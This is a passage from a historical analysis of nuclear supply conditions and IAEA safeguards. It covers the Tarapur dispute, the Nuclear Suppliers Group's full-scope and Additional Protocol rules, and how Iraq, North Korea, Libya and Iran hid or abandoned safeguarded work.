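The Act also fixed the penalties in advance. The United States would stop nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that exploded a nuclear device, ended IAEA safeguards or materially violated a safeguards agreement, unless the president found that stopping them would do more harm than good. In terms of the compliance test, Congress was trying to make the loss after detection more certain. A country that sold reprocessing equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state, for use under that state's own control, could also lose its nuclear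 imports from the United States.

### Tarapur

India was the first hard case. A 1963 agreement committed the United States to supply fuel for India's Tarapur nuclear power plant until 1993, and India held that a 1978 US law could not change that commitment. The US nuclear regulator refused two licences for the fuel in May 1980. President Carter overruled it a month later and authorised the export of nearly 40 tonnes of low-enriched uranium.

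Carter's message to Congress shows how much a supplier can depend on its own contract to keep safeguards in place. Carter (1980) explained in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* that if the United States withheld the fuel, India could say that the Americans had broken the agreement, leaving it free to reprocess the used American fuel at Tarapur. Supplying the fuel would keep the existing safeguards in force. Carter also wanted better relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block the shipments, but the Senate let them through by 48 to 46, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published records. Only one of the two shipments reached India.

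In July 1982 the United States proposed a substitute fuel supplier. President Ronald Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi agreed in principle to a solution in which France would consider providing the fuel, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US, India agree to end row over A-fuel supply*. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told parliament that the 1963 agreement would otherwise stay the same. The exchange, in Rajya Sabha's *Oral Answers to Questions* (1982), also shows that France wanted some safeguards to continue after 1993 and that India refused. *From Russia, with love, a nuclear offer*, a newspaper report from that autumn, says India was unlikely to accept a large Soviet power station because Moscow also insisted on safeguards. India and France announced a deal in November. The following year the United States promised safety-related parts for an Indian reactor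 if India could not find them elsewhere, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Shultz pledges India parts for A-unit if it needs them* (1983).

So the full-scope condition led to no extra inspection in India. France, which had no such law, took over the order, and India kept the rest of its programme closed to inspectors. Competition among suppliers had weakened the full-scope condition, but France and the Soviet Union both still demanded safeguards on what they would sell. Washington had an interest in the French deal because it kept inspectors at Tarapur. The Christian Science Monitor's *US, India mend diplomatic fences; Mrs. Gandhi seeks to change pro-Soviet image* reported that under the arrangement India would reprocess the American fuel already there only under international safeguards.

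### Argentina, Brazil and South Africa

Argentina is better evidence that a buyer will leave a supplier over full-scope safeguards. In 1979 it turned down a cheaper Canadian power reactor, for which Canada required them. It instead bought a reactor from West Germany and a heavy-water plant from Switzerland. Both sellers asked for safeguards only on the goods they supplied.

In November 1983, three weeks before handing over to an elected government, Argentina's military rulers announced that the country could enrich uranium. They had been secretly building a plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, since 1978. The head of the atomic energy commission, Admiral Carlos Castro Madero, blamed the United States for refusing to supply enriched uranium for Argentina's research reactors and for those it hoped to export. The timing is consistent with his explanation, since work began in the year of the US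 Act. Of the cases here, this is the one in which the cutoff most plausibly led to a new sensitive plant, but the cutoff was probably not the only reason. Argentina had already chosen power reactors that ran on natural uranium to avoid depending on foreign enrichment, and its rival Brazil had bought enrichment technology in 1975.

Brazil had made that purchase in June 1975, in a deal with West Germany for up to eight power reactors with enrichment and reprocessing plants. American officials thought the safeguards too loose. Trouble with American supply probably helped bring about the deal, though the 1978 Act came too late to have caused it. In 1974 the United States had stopped taking firm orders for enrichment because its plants were fully booked, which left the fuel for Brazil's planned reactors in doubt. At that stage Brazil was worried about whether it would get the fuel at all, rather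 than about the inspections it would have to accept in return.

The German enrichment process, which forced uranium gas through curved nozzles, never became commercially useful. From about 1979 the Brazilian armed forces ran a second programme outside safeguards. The navy built gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed, and in September 1987 President José Sarney announced that Brazil could enrich uranium. The NSG's rule on copied plants would not have covered the centrifuges, because it classes centrifuges and nozzles as different types. The American cutoff may have strengthened the case for the navy's work, but Brazil had wanted the whole fuel cycle since at least 1975. The disappointing German technology and competition with Argentina probably explain much of the remaining motive.

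South Africa had started earlier still. It announced in July 1970 that it could enrich uranium, using a variation on the same German method, and it completed its first plant, at Valindaba near Pretoria, in 1975. In the mid-1970s the United States stopped sending highly enriched fuel for South Africa's research reactor. After 1978 it also refused to deliver the enriched uranium it had contracted to supply for Koeberg, a French-built power station near Cape Town. South Africa began making the research fuel itself, bought Koeberg's first fuel through dealers in Europe, and built a second enrichment plant to supply the station from then on. The cutoff gave South Africa a practical reason to build the second plant, but it does not explain the first, which produced the uranium for six bombs.

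### What the missing meetings cost

After September 1977, the NSG did not hold another full meeting until March 1991. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union had wanted to keep meeting, but France saw no point and worried about how developing countries would react. The Carter administration had meanwhile turned to an international study of the fuel cycle, which it hoped would persuade others to give up reprocessing. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, told Stewart decades later that this had in effect put off the full-scope question indefinitely.

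Pakistan was already buying parts for an enrichment plant. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had obtained centrifuge designs from the European enrichment company Urenco, was equipping the plant through Urenco's suppliers. Many of the parts had ordinary industrial uses, so they were not on the trigger list. These included inverters, which control the frequency of an electric current. Factories use inverters in all kinds of machinery, but some run at frequencies high enough to drive centrifuges.

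Stewart writes that British officials suspected the purchases as early as 1976, though the National Security Archive dates the discovery to 1978 and 1979. In October 1978 Britain decided to put inverters under export control and began asking other governments to do the same. It approached five countries that it knew made them, and then six more that might. It did not approach a larger group of countries that could have made them if they wished, including the Soviet Union, China, India and South Africa. By then Pakistan had working centrifuges. Some governments added controls during the 1980s, but coverage stayed uneven. Britain tried to cover centrifuge components through the Zangger Committee in 1981, but that committee could deal only with equipment made specially for nuclear use.

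Stewart thinks a working NSG would probably have coordinated these controls. That seems right for the 1980s as a whole, but less certain for the inverters. The same British papers show officials wary of telling Moscow about Pakistan in case the Soviet Union, a member of the group, exploited the information. France also preferred informal approaches. A meeting would not have removed either problem. The members lacked a routine for sharing refusals and adding items, and they could have set one up without settling full-scope safeguards. Instead, the dispute over that condition, the most ambitious one, held up work on which they might have agreed.

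### How full-scope safeguards became the rule

The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme around the 1991 Gulf War brought the suppliers back together. The United States, West Germany and several others already required full-scope safeguards, and in 1990 a committee at the NPT review conference had called on all suppliers to do the same. France had been the largest obstacle, but by March 1991 it was telling other governments that it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards, and in August 1992 it joined the NPT. Its old policy of keeping its distance made less sense after the Cold War and was hurting its credibility on disarmament.

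The members adopted the rule at a meeting in Warsaw that ended on 3 April 1992. Any significant new nuclear export to a state without nuclear weapons would require IAEA safeguards on all the state's current and future nuclear activities. Suppliers could make exceptions on safety grounds and honour existing contracts, although they were supposed to make those contracts comply with the rule as soon as possible. Congress had refused to exempt existing contracts in 1978, which led to the long quarrel over Tarapur. At the same meeting the group completed a second set of controls for goods with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses. It also agreed to meet at least once a year and to tell one another when they refused a licence. On enrichment and reprocessing, the members still agreed only to exercise "restraint".

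### Why three holdouts accepted inspection

Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had all agreed to comprehensive safeguards by the time of the Warsaw meeting. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and signed its safeguards agreement that September. Argentina and Brazil created their own inspection agency, ABACC, in July 1991, with each country's inspectors checking the other's sites. That December the two countries signed an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA that put all their nuclear material under both agencies' safeguards, and it took effect in 1994. Suppliers later accepted this agreement as a possible substitute for the Additional Protocol, according to World Politics Review's *NSG’s India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach*.

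The 1992 rule therefore cannot have brought them in. If anything, their joining may have encouraged suppliers to adopt the rule, because a supplier loses few sales by setting a condition that nearly all its customers already meet.

Earlier supply conditions are a more plausible explanation. The United States had refused nuclear exports to all three countries since the late 1970s, and in 1990 West Germany, Brazil's main supplier and an important one for Argentina, announced that it too would require full-scope safeguards. That removed much of their remaining alternative supply. The German decision came close enough to the founding of ABACC that it could have influenced it, and the Argentine and Brazilian governments both wanted foreign technology and credit.

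But most of the progress between Argentina and Brazil came before it. They signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, while both were under military rule. After civilians took office in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, the two presidents issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy, and in 1987 Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, showed Sarney round Pilcaniyeu. In 1990 Brazil's next president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a shaft that the military had dug for a nuclear test. Over those years both countries changed governments and came to see each other differently, while American supply conditions hardly changed. The creation of ABACC fits this reading, because it let the two countries inspect each other as well as accept IAEA safeguards. If they had mainly wanted to satisfy a supplier, they could have just signed a standard agreement with the IAEA.

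The domestic explanation is even stronger for South Africa. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon ordered the bombs dismantled. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and the government was preparing to negotiate an end to white rule. De Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation, and access to nuclear trade was a small part of that. South Africa had built its arsenal during the fuel cutoff, which had been in force for more than a decade.

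India is a contrasting test of the supply explanation, since it faced the same American law and later the same rule from every major supplier. France announced in 1993 that it would stop fuelling Tarapur when the existing arrangement ended that October. Some Indian officials saw this as a ploy to make their country sign the NPT, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993), but India still did not sign.

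## The Additional Protocol and the attempt to make it a condition of supply, 1991 to 2026

In April 1992, suppliers adopted the full-scope rule, which required buyers to accept comprehensive IAEA safeguards. Iraq, a member of the NPT, had had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force since 1972. About twice a year, IAEA inspectors had checked the fuel for Iraq's research reactors at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and had always found it there. Meanwhile, Iraq had been running a large weapons programme, partly on the same site.

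### What inspectors missed in Iraq

IAEA inspectors at Tuwaitha visited the few places where Iraq had declared nuclear material. Their routine access was limited to agreed strategic points, which excluded dozens of nearby buildings. In some of those buildings, Iraqi scientists were testing ways to enrich uranium. They also separated a few grams of plutonium, some of it from uranium they had secretly irradiated in a reactor the IAEA was inspecting.

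Iraq's main enrichment method used large magnets to bend a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms. Uranium-235 is slightly lighter than uranium-238, so its path curves more tightly and a collector can catch it separately. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and then dropped it as wasteful. Suppliers were not watching for the equipment. Iraq developed the machines at Tuwaitha and began installing them in an undeclared plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. A separate centrifuge project relied on German parts and advice.

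After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq planned to divert even its declared material, extracting the highly enriched uranium from inspected reactor fuel to make one bomb within months. Inspectors came that November, found the fuel in place and reported nothing wrong. Allied bombing interrupted the work in January 1991, and the IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995. Because inspections were six months apart, inspectors might not have discovered the loss until Iraq had already used the uranium.

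After the war, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in Iraq. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying off the enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. The agency could in principle have demanded a special inspection of an undeclared site years earlier, but it had little basis for doing so because the reports it received covered declared nuclear material. Hibbs (2010), in *Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA Additional Protocol*, traces the protocol to this failure and says that North Korea's refusal in 1993 to resolve discrepancies in its plutonium accounts gave the protocol further impetus.

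### What the protocol adds

The IAEA started with changes it could make under existing agreements. In 1992 its Board asked states to hand over the design of a new plant when they decided to build it, instead of about six months before nuclear material arrived. In 1995 the agency adopted environmental sampling at places its inspectors could already visit. It needed each state's consent for new legal powers, so in May 1997 the Board approved a model text, INFCIRC/540, known as the Model Additional Protocol. Each state that agrees to a protocol adds it to its existing safeguards agreement.

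Under the protocol, a state has to declare a good deal that involves no nuclear material at all. Its declarations, most of which it updates every year, include:

- Research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle, even where no nuclear material is present.
- A description of every building on a nuclear site, with a map.
- Factories that make sensitive equipment, such as the rotors of centrifuges.
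- Uranium mines and larger stocks of uranium too impure for enrichment.
- Further processing of certain wastes that contain plutonium or highly enriched uranium.
- Plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

Every three months the state also reports its exports of listed nuclear equipment. The IAEA can then ask an importing state with a protocol to confirm what it received. If a supplier reports shipping parts for a reprocessing plant and the buyer has never declared one, the agency has a specific discrepancy to ask about.

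Inspectors can follow up such questions through "complementary access" under the protocol. They must normally give at least 24 hours' notice. If they are already inspecting a nuclear site, they can ask to see any other place on it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. On a nuclear site, they can visit a building simply to check that it holds nothing undeclared. Elsewhere, they generally need a question or an inconsistency to resolve, and must first give the state a chance to explain. The IAEA may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so these visits are meant to be selective.

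Environmental sampling looks for traces of nuclear material that a state cannot easily clean away. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the mix of uranium or plutonium isotopes in particles too small to see. A particle of highly enriched uranium in a building where the state has declared only natural uranium needs an explanation. Under the protocol, the agency can ask to take samples at any location it names. A state that cannot let inspectors in must make every reasonable effort to offer a nearby place or another way to settle the question. States can also restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, as long as they can still do their job.

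At Tuwaitha, these rules would have required Iraq to describe the neighbouring buildings, and inspectors who had come to count fuel could have asked to enter one the same day. The rules would have helped less at Tarmiya, which was not part of any declared site. The agency would still have needed satellite pictures, trade records or another government's intelligence to give it a reason to look there.

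The protocol also lets the IAEA eventually conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, though the evaluation can take years. Without a protocol, the agency can conclude this only about the material the state has declared. The EU (2026) told the IAEA's Board that the agency had reached the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still working on it for 63.

### The push to require it

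In February 2004, as information about his network was becoming public, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan confessed to selling enrichment technology abroad. The network had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. A week later President George W. Bush proposed two new supply rules. Suppliers should refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant. From the following year, only states that had signed an Additional Protocol should be able to import equipment for their civil nuclear programmes. The second rule would have covered even ordinary power reactors. The United States did not bring its own protocol into force until January 2009.

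The G8, a group of large industrial states that then included Russia, took up the idea in June 2004. Its leaders called the protocol an essential new standard for nuclear supply and aimed to have the NSG change its guidelines by the end of 2005. They also agreed not to start any new transfers of enrichment or reprocessing technology to additional states for a year, a pause they later renewed.

The NSG had been encouraging states to adopt the protocol since 2000 without requiring it. In 2005 its members acknowledged discussing a requirement, and in 2006 they adopted an "approach" to the discussion. Hibbs reports that they then put the general requirement aside until they had settled new rules for enrichment and reprocessing exports, which they expected to be easier to agree on. By 2008 the Bush administration had given up on banning these exports to newcomers, and the United States led the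 drafting of criteria that buyers would have to meet, including having an Additional Protocol. In July 2009 the G8 states endorsed that condition for sensitive exports and began following the draft themselves.

### Four objectors

Opposition inside the NSG came from Brazil, Argentina, South Africa and Turkey. Turkey's protocol had been in force since 2001 and South Africa's since 2002, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), so the burden of inspection cannot have been their main objection. They opposed letting suppliers add conditions that the NPT did not contain.

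South Africa objected from the start to making the protocol a requirement for sensitive transfers. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states that includes South Africa, takes the same position. Members argue that Article IV of the NPT already entitles them to nuclear trade, and that a state with comprehensive safeguards has done everything the treaty requires.

In 2009 Turkey objected to another part of the draft, which let suppliers refuse a sale because of "general conditions of stability and security". Turkish officials feared that suppliers would treat Turkey as part of the Middle East and use this clause against it. In June 2010 some members offered to drop the clause, but others would not. By then Turkey was objecting to any limits on access beyond those in the NPT.

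Argentina gave little explanation for refusing the protocol, while Brazil gave many reasons. It argued that states without nuclear weapons should not accept stricter inspection while the nuclear powers were failing to disarm. In 2010 its minister of strategic affairs called the protocol a tool of industrial espionage. In other Brazilian accounts, the protocol was unnecessary because Brazil's constitution and a Latin American treaty already ruled out nuclear weapons. Hibbs adds, as a less public reason, that a protocol would oblige Brazil to disclose any stocks of high-level waste, which would show what its military programme had done.

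The disarmament argument had some political force, but the record suggests it was not the deciding factor. Brazilian officials told Hibbs that the prospects for a protocol would worsen if the United States failed to ratify New START, an arms reduction treaty with Russia. The US Senate approved the treaty in December 2010, and Brazil still did not sign a protocol. The concern about secrets is better supported. In 2004 Brazil had quarrelled with the IAEA over how much of the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant inspectors could see under its existing safeguards.

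### What the suppliers agreed in 2011

After seven years of debate, the NSG, then 46 governments, met at Noordwijk in the Netherlands in June 2011 and agreed on a rule for exports related to enrichment and reprocessing. The rule does not cover reactors or reactor fuel, which remain subject to the 1992 condition of comprehensive safeguards. It replaced the old call for "restraint" with a list of criteria. Among other things, a buyer must belong to the NPT, accept permanent safeguards on the plant and commit to IAEA safety standards.

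The buyer must also have comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol "or, pending this," be implementing suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA, "including a regional accounting and control arrangement" that the agency's Board has approved. The only two such arrangements were Euratom's, whose members without nuclear weapons all had protocols anyway, and the agreement involving ABACC, the inspection agency that Argentina and Brazil founded in 1991.

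The 2008 draft would have accepted a regional arrangement "which operates to achieve the same objective" as a protocol. Hibbs objected that ABACC does not achieve that objective, since its agreement with the IAEA resembles an ordinary safeguards agreement and gives inspectors none of the protocol's extra rights. The final 2011 text is more careful. It omits the claim of a shared objective and accepts the arrangement as a temporary substitute, but sets no date by which it must end. Neither Argentina nor Brazil had signed a protocol by the end of 2024.

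Supporters of the compromise concede much of this. Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, in *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, agree that ABACC is weaker than a protocol and falls short of the standard other states expect. They write with inside knowledge, as Goorevich chaired the NSG's consultative group. In their view, the suppliers accepted ABACC because Argentina and Brazil already had the sensitive technologies, and because the two neighbours had built confidence by inspecting each other for years without a problem. ABACC told a 2025 meeting of NPT members that it had carried out more than 3,600 inspections, over 350 of them unannounced. But inspections of declared plants cannot show that there are no undeclared ones, which was the weakness Iraq had exposed. The stronger argument for the exemption is that it gave the two countries little they lacked, since they could already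 enrich uranium on their own.

The condition also changed little in practice. Jonas and colleagues describe the new text as an attempt to write down what suppliers were already doing, and Hibbs had made the same point the year before. Few states try to buy an enrichment or reprocessing plant, so few will face the condition.

### The reactors Russia sold to Egypt

Far more states want power reactors than enrichment plants. In November 2015 Russia agreed to build four reactors for Egypt at El Dabaa and to lend up to $25 billion towards the cost. The final contracts, which also cover fuel, followed in December 2017, and construction began in July 2022. Egypt has had comprehensive safeguards since 1982 but has no Additional Protocol. The sale still complies with the NSG guidelines, although they would have called for Russia to refuse if Egypt had asked for an enrichment plant instead.

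At El Dabaa, inspectors will be able to count the fuel as they do at other power reactors, but they will not have the right to complementary access elsewhere in Egypt. That right matters because in 2005 the IAEA reported that Egypt had failed to declare some earlier uranium experiments, although they were small and the agency found no sign of a weapons programme.

Egypt has long refused to take on further non-proliferation duties while Israel stays outside the NPT, so it might have turned down a supplier that insisted on an Additional Protocol. Whether it would have is unknown, because Russia did not make the protocol a condition, although it had joined the other G8 leaders in 2004 in calling it an essential standard for supply. Russia's offer of a plant with decades of fuel and a large loan was about as much as any supplier could make. Under the joining test, the Russian contract is also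 Egypt's outside option against any other supplier that asks for a protocol.

### Bowen's ways out of the deadlock

*Stronger International Safeguards as a Condition of Supply to Nuclear Energy Programs* (Bowen 2021) gives the fullest account of why the general rule failed. Most of the NSG's 48 members supported the requirement, but the group decides by consensus. Three members with power reactors, Argentina, Brazil and Belarus, had no protocol in force. An immediate rule would have cut them off from fuel and parts for running reactors, and a protocol can take years to negotiate and ratify. Other members had customers to protect, such as China in Pakistan and Russia in Belarus. Two members, South Africa and Belarus, also belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, which opposed the requirement on principle.

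Bowen offers several ways around these obstacles. The simplest is to reuse the 2011 wording for all nuclear exports. In effect, this would require a protocol from every state without nuclear weapons except Argentina and Brazil. The NSG would have to word the condition so that other states could not escape it by setting up their own regional agencies. The condition would still disrupt trade with Pakistan and Belarus.

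A second option is to exempt existing contracts, either with a new clause or by adding the protocol to the 1992 rule, whose exemptions would then apply to it. Bowen warns that suppliers could stretch such an exemption, as critics say China did when it sold Pakistan more reactors under an old agreement. El Dabaa would be exempt if the NSG exempted every contract signed before the new rule, but not if it exempted only those signed before the IAEA approved the model protocol in 1997. Russia would have good reason to block a rule with the earlier cutoff.

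Bowen's last proposal is a grace period. The NSG would announce the rule at once but apply it only from January 2025 or 2027, to give states time to bring protocols into force. This would help where parliaments are slow to approve the protocol, but it would do little about Brazil or Egypt, whose governments have decided against it. Combining the grace period with an exemption for old contracts would probably have the best chance of consensus, but it would leave out many of the states that the rule is meant to reach.

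The first of Bowen's dates passed without a rule. Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly survey of nuclear policy (2026) found governments still divided along much the same lines. Two groups of mostly Western and allied states wanted to make the protocol a condition of new supply contracts. The Non-Aligned Movement opposed this, and Brazil, Egypt and South Africa argued that each state should decide for itself.

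### Who joined without a rule

Most states with an Additional Protocol accepted it without a binding rule making it a condition of supply. More than 60 had signed before Bush made his proposal in 2004. Hibbs counted 101 states with a protocol by August 2010, ten months before the Noordwijk agreement. The total reached 143 at the end of 2024. Individual suppliers may have persuaded some of these states, since the United States and Japan have written the protocol into bilateral agreements. The NSG's rule can explain very few cases, because it covers goods that hardly any of these states were trying to buy.

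Published totals differ because they count different groups:

- The IAEA's figure of 137 for the end of 2024 covers states that have both comprehensive safeguards and a protocol. Adding the five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT and India, which have protocols to more limited agreements, gives 143.
- By June 2025 the two figures were 138 and 144, after Saint Vincent and the Grenadines joined. Hiroshima Prefecture gives 144 as the number of NPT members without nuclear weapons, but that total includes the six states with more limited agreements.
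- Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, according to the EU. That makes 140 and 146 by addition.
- The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* gives a share of 73 percent, which is 137 out of the 188 states that it counts as having no nuclear weapons.

By the end of 2024, 155 states had signed an Additional Protocol, but 12 of them had not brought it into force, including Belarus, Algeria, Malaysia and Iran. Iran applied its protocol provisionally from January 2016 until February 2021.

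The protocol added little burden for many of the states that joined, because they had almost nothing to inspect. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists 99 states with a simplified form of comprehensive safeguards for countries with little or no nuclear material. About 45 states with comprehensive safeguards lacked a protocol, so at least 54 of those 99 must have had one. Recent additions include Djibouti, Vanuatu and Timor-Leste. But the protocol is also in force in Japan, Germany, South Korea and Canada, which have large nuclear industries and would have had much to lose from intrusive inspection. Iraq brought its protocol into force in October 2012.

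In 2010 Hibbs named six states with significant nuclear activities and no protocol: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. None of them had one by the end of 2024, although the number of states with a protocol had risen by 42. In 2026 the EU was still urging Syria to conclude one. Saudi Arabia, which plans to build power reactors, has no protocol either. Its proposed agreement with the United States allows inspections at two hours' notice only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Israel and Pakistan also lack a protocol.

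## States that accepted safeguards and then cheated or withdrew, 1985 to 2026

North Korea, Libya and Iran all joined the NPT and signed comprehensive safeguards agreements, and all three hid enrichment or reprocessing work from the IAEA. North Korea eventually left the treaty and kept its plants. Libya bought centrifuges on the black market, and Iran built and tested them at undeclared sites. Defenders of safeguards argue that inspection exposed such states, or at least made cheating slower and more expensive, but that holds better for some of these cases than for others.

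### North Korea's plutonium

The Soviet Union supplied North Korea with a small research reactor in the 1960s and trained its scientists, but North Korea itself built the reactor that later produced its plutonium. That reactor started up in 1986 at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang. It burned natural uranium from domestic mines and resembled Britain's Calder Hall reactors, whose design Britain had published. Because no foreign supplier had sold North Korea the reactor, none could have required inspections as a condition of sale.

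A Soviet promise of power reactors helped bring North Korea into the NPT in December 1985, but the Soviet Union never supplied the reactors. The treaty gave North Korea 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement. The process took more than six years, partly because the IAEA first sent the wrong form. When the agreement took effect in April 1992, the Yongbyon reactor had been running for six years without inspectors, and a large reprocessing plant stood beside it.

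North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Inspectors could check the date by measuring americium. Newly separated plutonium contains almost none, but its isotope plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, so the amount shows how long ago the separation took place. The samples indicated several separations between 1989 and 1991, and the plutonium did not match the waste that supposedly came from the same process. American satellite pictures also showed two nearby sites that looked like hidden waste stores.

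In February 1993 the IAEA asked North Korea to allow a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused, and in March it gave the three months' notice that the NPT requires for withdrawal. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

North Korea is the strongest case for the claim that safeguards reveal a breach. Inspectors found the discrepancy within months, from traces at a plant the state had declared. But they arrived after North Korea had separated the plutonium, and they never learned how much there was. In the spring of 1994 the state removed about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor without letting inspectors record where each had been, which destroyed most of the remaining evidence.

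### Two reactors for a freeze

The United States considered bombing Yongbyon but instead offered North Korea a deal. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea would freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant and stop building two larger reactors, and IAEA inspectors would monitor the freeze. In return, North Korea would get 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two modern power reactors, targeted for 2003. It did not have to account for its plutonium until much of the construction of the power reactors was complete, but it had to do so before their key nuclear parts were delivered.

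The seals and cameras at Yongbyon worked for eight years. The fuel rods, which held about 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, or at least three significant quantities, stayed in storage. The two larger reactors, which could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, were never finished. The offer of supply therefore limited North Korea's weapons material, even though its government had already been caught making a false declaration.

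The freeze covered only known plants. During the 1990s North Korea obtained centrifuges and designs from A. Q. Khan's network. In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was working on enrichment, and the oil deliveries then stopped. In December North Korea removed the seals and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had served the rest of its notice period in 1993. It reprocessed the stored rods and tested a bomb in October 2006.

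People still disagree about who was responsible for the collapse of the Agreed Framework with North Korea. Its critics cite the secret centrifuges as proof of bad faith. Its defenders reply that enrichment was still years from producing anything useful, while the plutonium was already available, so Washington gave up a working freeze to punish a distant threat. Later evidence partly supports both sides. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges, so the enrichment programme was serious. But by then the country had already tested two bombs, and at least the first had used plutonium.

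North Korea lost little at first by leaving the NPT. A comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts only while the state belongs to the treaty, and the treaty does not require a departing member to return anything or to keep inspectors at plants it built as a member. North Korea did lose the oil deliveries and two reactors. But the reactors were years behind schedule, as workers had poured the first concrete only in August 2002. The IAEA's Board reported the case to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no broad sanctions until five days after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test.

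Under the compliance test, detection was certain in 2003 because North Korea announced its own withdrawal. The weak term was the loss that followed. Governments had more than three years to respond but could not agree on a penalty. China in particular did not want to put much pressure on its neighbour.

### How the Khan network avoided supplier controls

From the 1980s Khan and his partners reversed the trade that had equipped Pakistan's enrichment plant, and sold to foreign governments. Their methods worked against each stage of the supplier controls:

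- Export officials compare goods with a list. The network ordered parts that were not on the list, or fell just short of the listed specification, and finished them elsewhere.
- Officials also ask who the final user is. The network gave them trading companies in Dubai, which then sent the goods on under new papers.
- Suppliers watch the firms known to make nuclear equipment. The network had parts made by ordinary engineering workshops, including one in Malaysia that turned out thousands of aluminium components and said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry.
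- A refused buyer normally lacks the designs as well as the goods. Khan sold the drawings, along with training and advice.

Malaysia was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had weak export controls, but membership did little to stop suppliers in two member states, Turkey and South Africa. Turkish firms supplied motors and electronics, and a South African firm built the pipework that feeds uranium gas through the centrifuges. Each workshop saw only part of the order, and a customs officer looking at a crate of pumps or aluminium tubes had little reason to suspect they were for enriching uranium.

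### Libya's crates

Libya joined the NPT in 1975, and its safeguards agreement took effect in 1980. The Soviet Union supplied a research reactor at Tajoura, near Tripoli, which IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors missed small undeclared experiments that Libya did there in the 1980s, which included separating plutonium, though far less than a significant quantity.

Libya's larger breach involved almost nothing that inspectors were checking. In 1997 it received 20 complete centrifuges from Khan's network and parts for another 200. It later ordered 10,000 more advanced machines, and it obtained uranium gas and drawings for a bomb. It had connected nine centrifuges by 2000, but most of the programme's other equipment remained in boxes.

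Libyan envoys approached Britain in March 2003 about giving up their country's weapons programmes. That October, acting on American and British intelligence, German and Italian authorities diverted the ship *BBC China* to an Italian port and found centrifuge parts from a workshop in Malaysia on board. Libya renounced its weapons programmes in December. Accounts differ on whether the seizure, years of sanctions or the invasion of Iraq mattered most. The seizure cannot have started the process, because talks had already begun, but it made further denial pointless.

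Export controls left buyers with a black market where prices were high and key parts were often missing, which was enough to defeat a country with few engineers but only delayed a more capable one. Libya reportedly spent around $100 million and had almost nothing working after six years. It had still not received the rotors for its advanced centrifuges, which are the hardest parts to make. Iran began buying from the same network in 1987 and ended up with thousands of working centrifuges. It had far more engineers than Libya and learned to make the parts itself.

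Intelligence agencies, not IAEA safeguards, uncovered Libya's breach by infiltrating the A. Q. Khan network, which had supplied Libya. IAEA inspectors later traced more of the network's trade by comparing what Libya handed over with what other customers had bought.

The IAEA Board found Libya in breach in March 2004 but praised its cooperation and reported the matter to the Security Council for information only. Libya gave up the equipment, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions. Leniency made sense as a way to get the material out quickly. But in 2011, as NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, North Korea's government said that disarming had left Libya open to attack.

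### Iran and the suppliers who left

The United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Iran in 1957 and supplied a research reactor in Tehran, which started up in 1967 on highly enriched fuel. Iran joined the NPT early, and its comprehensive safeguards took effect in May 1974. A West German company began building two power reactors at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast, and Iran bought a share in a French enrichment plant.

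Almost all of Iran's foreign nuclear supply ended with the revolution of 1979. The United States cut off fuel, the German company left Bushehr unfinished, and France did not deliver enriched uranium from the plant Iran had helped pay for. Iran lost its supply for political reasons, not because anyone had caught it breaking its safeguards agreement, so it had less to lose by cheating later. Iranian officials have long cited this loss as the reason they want to enrich uranium at home. It is a fair reason for distrusting suppliers but not for secrecy. Iran also made its first purchase from Khan's network during a war with Iraq, which was using chemical weapons and had a nuclear programme of its own.

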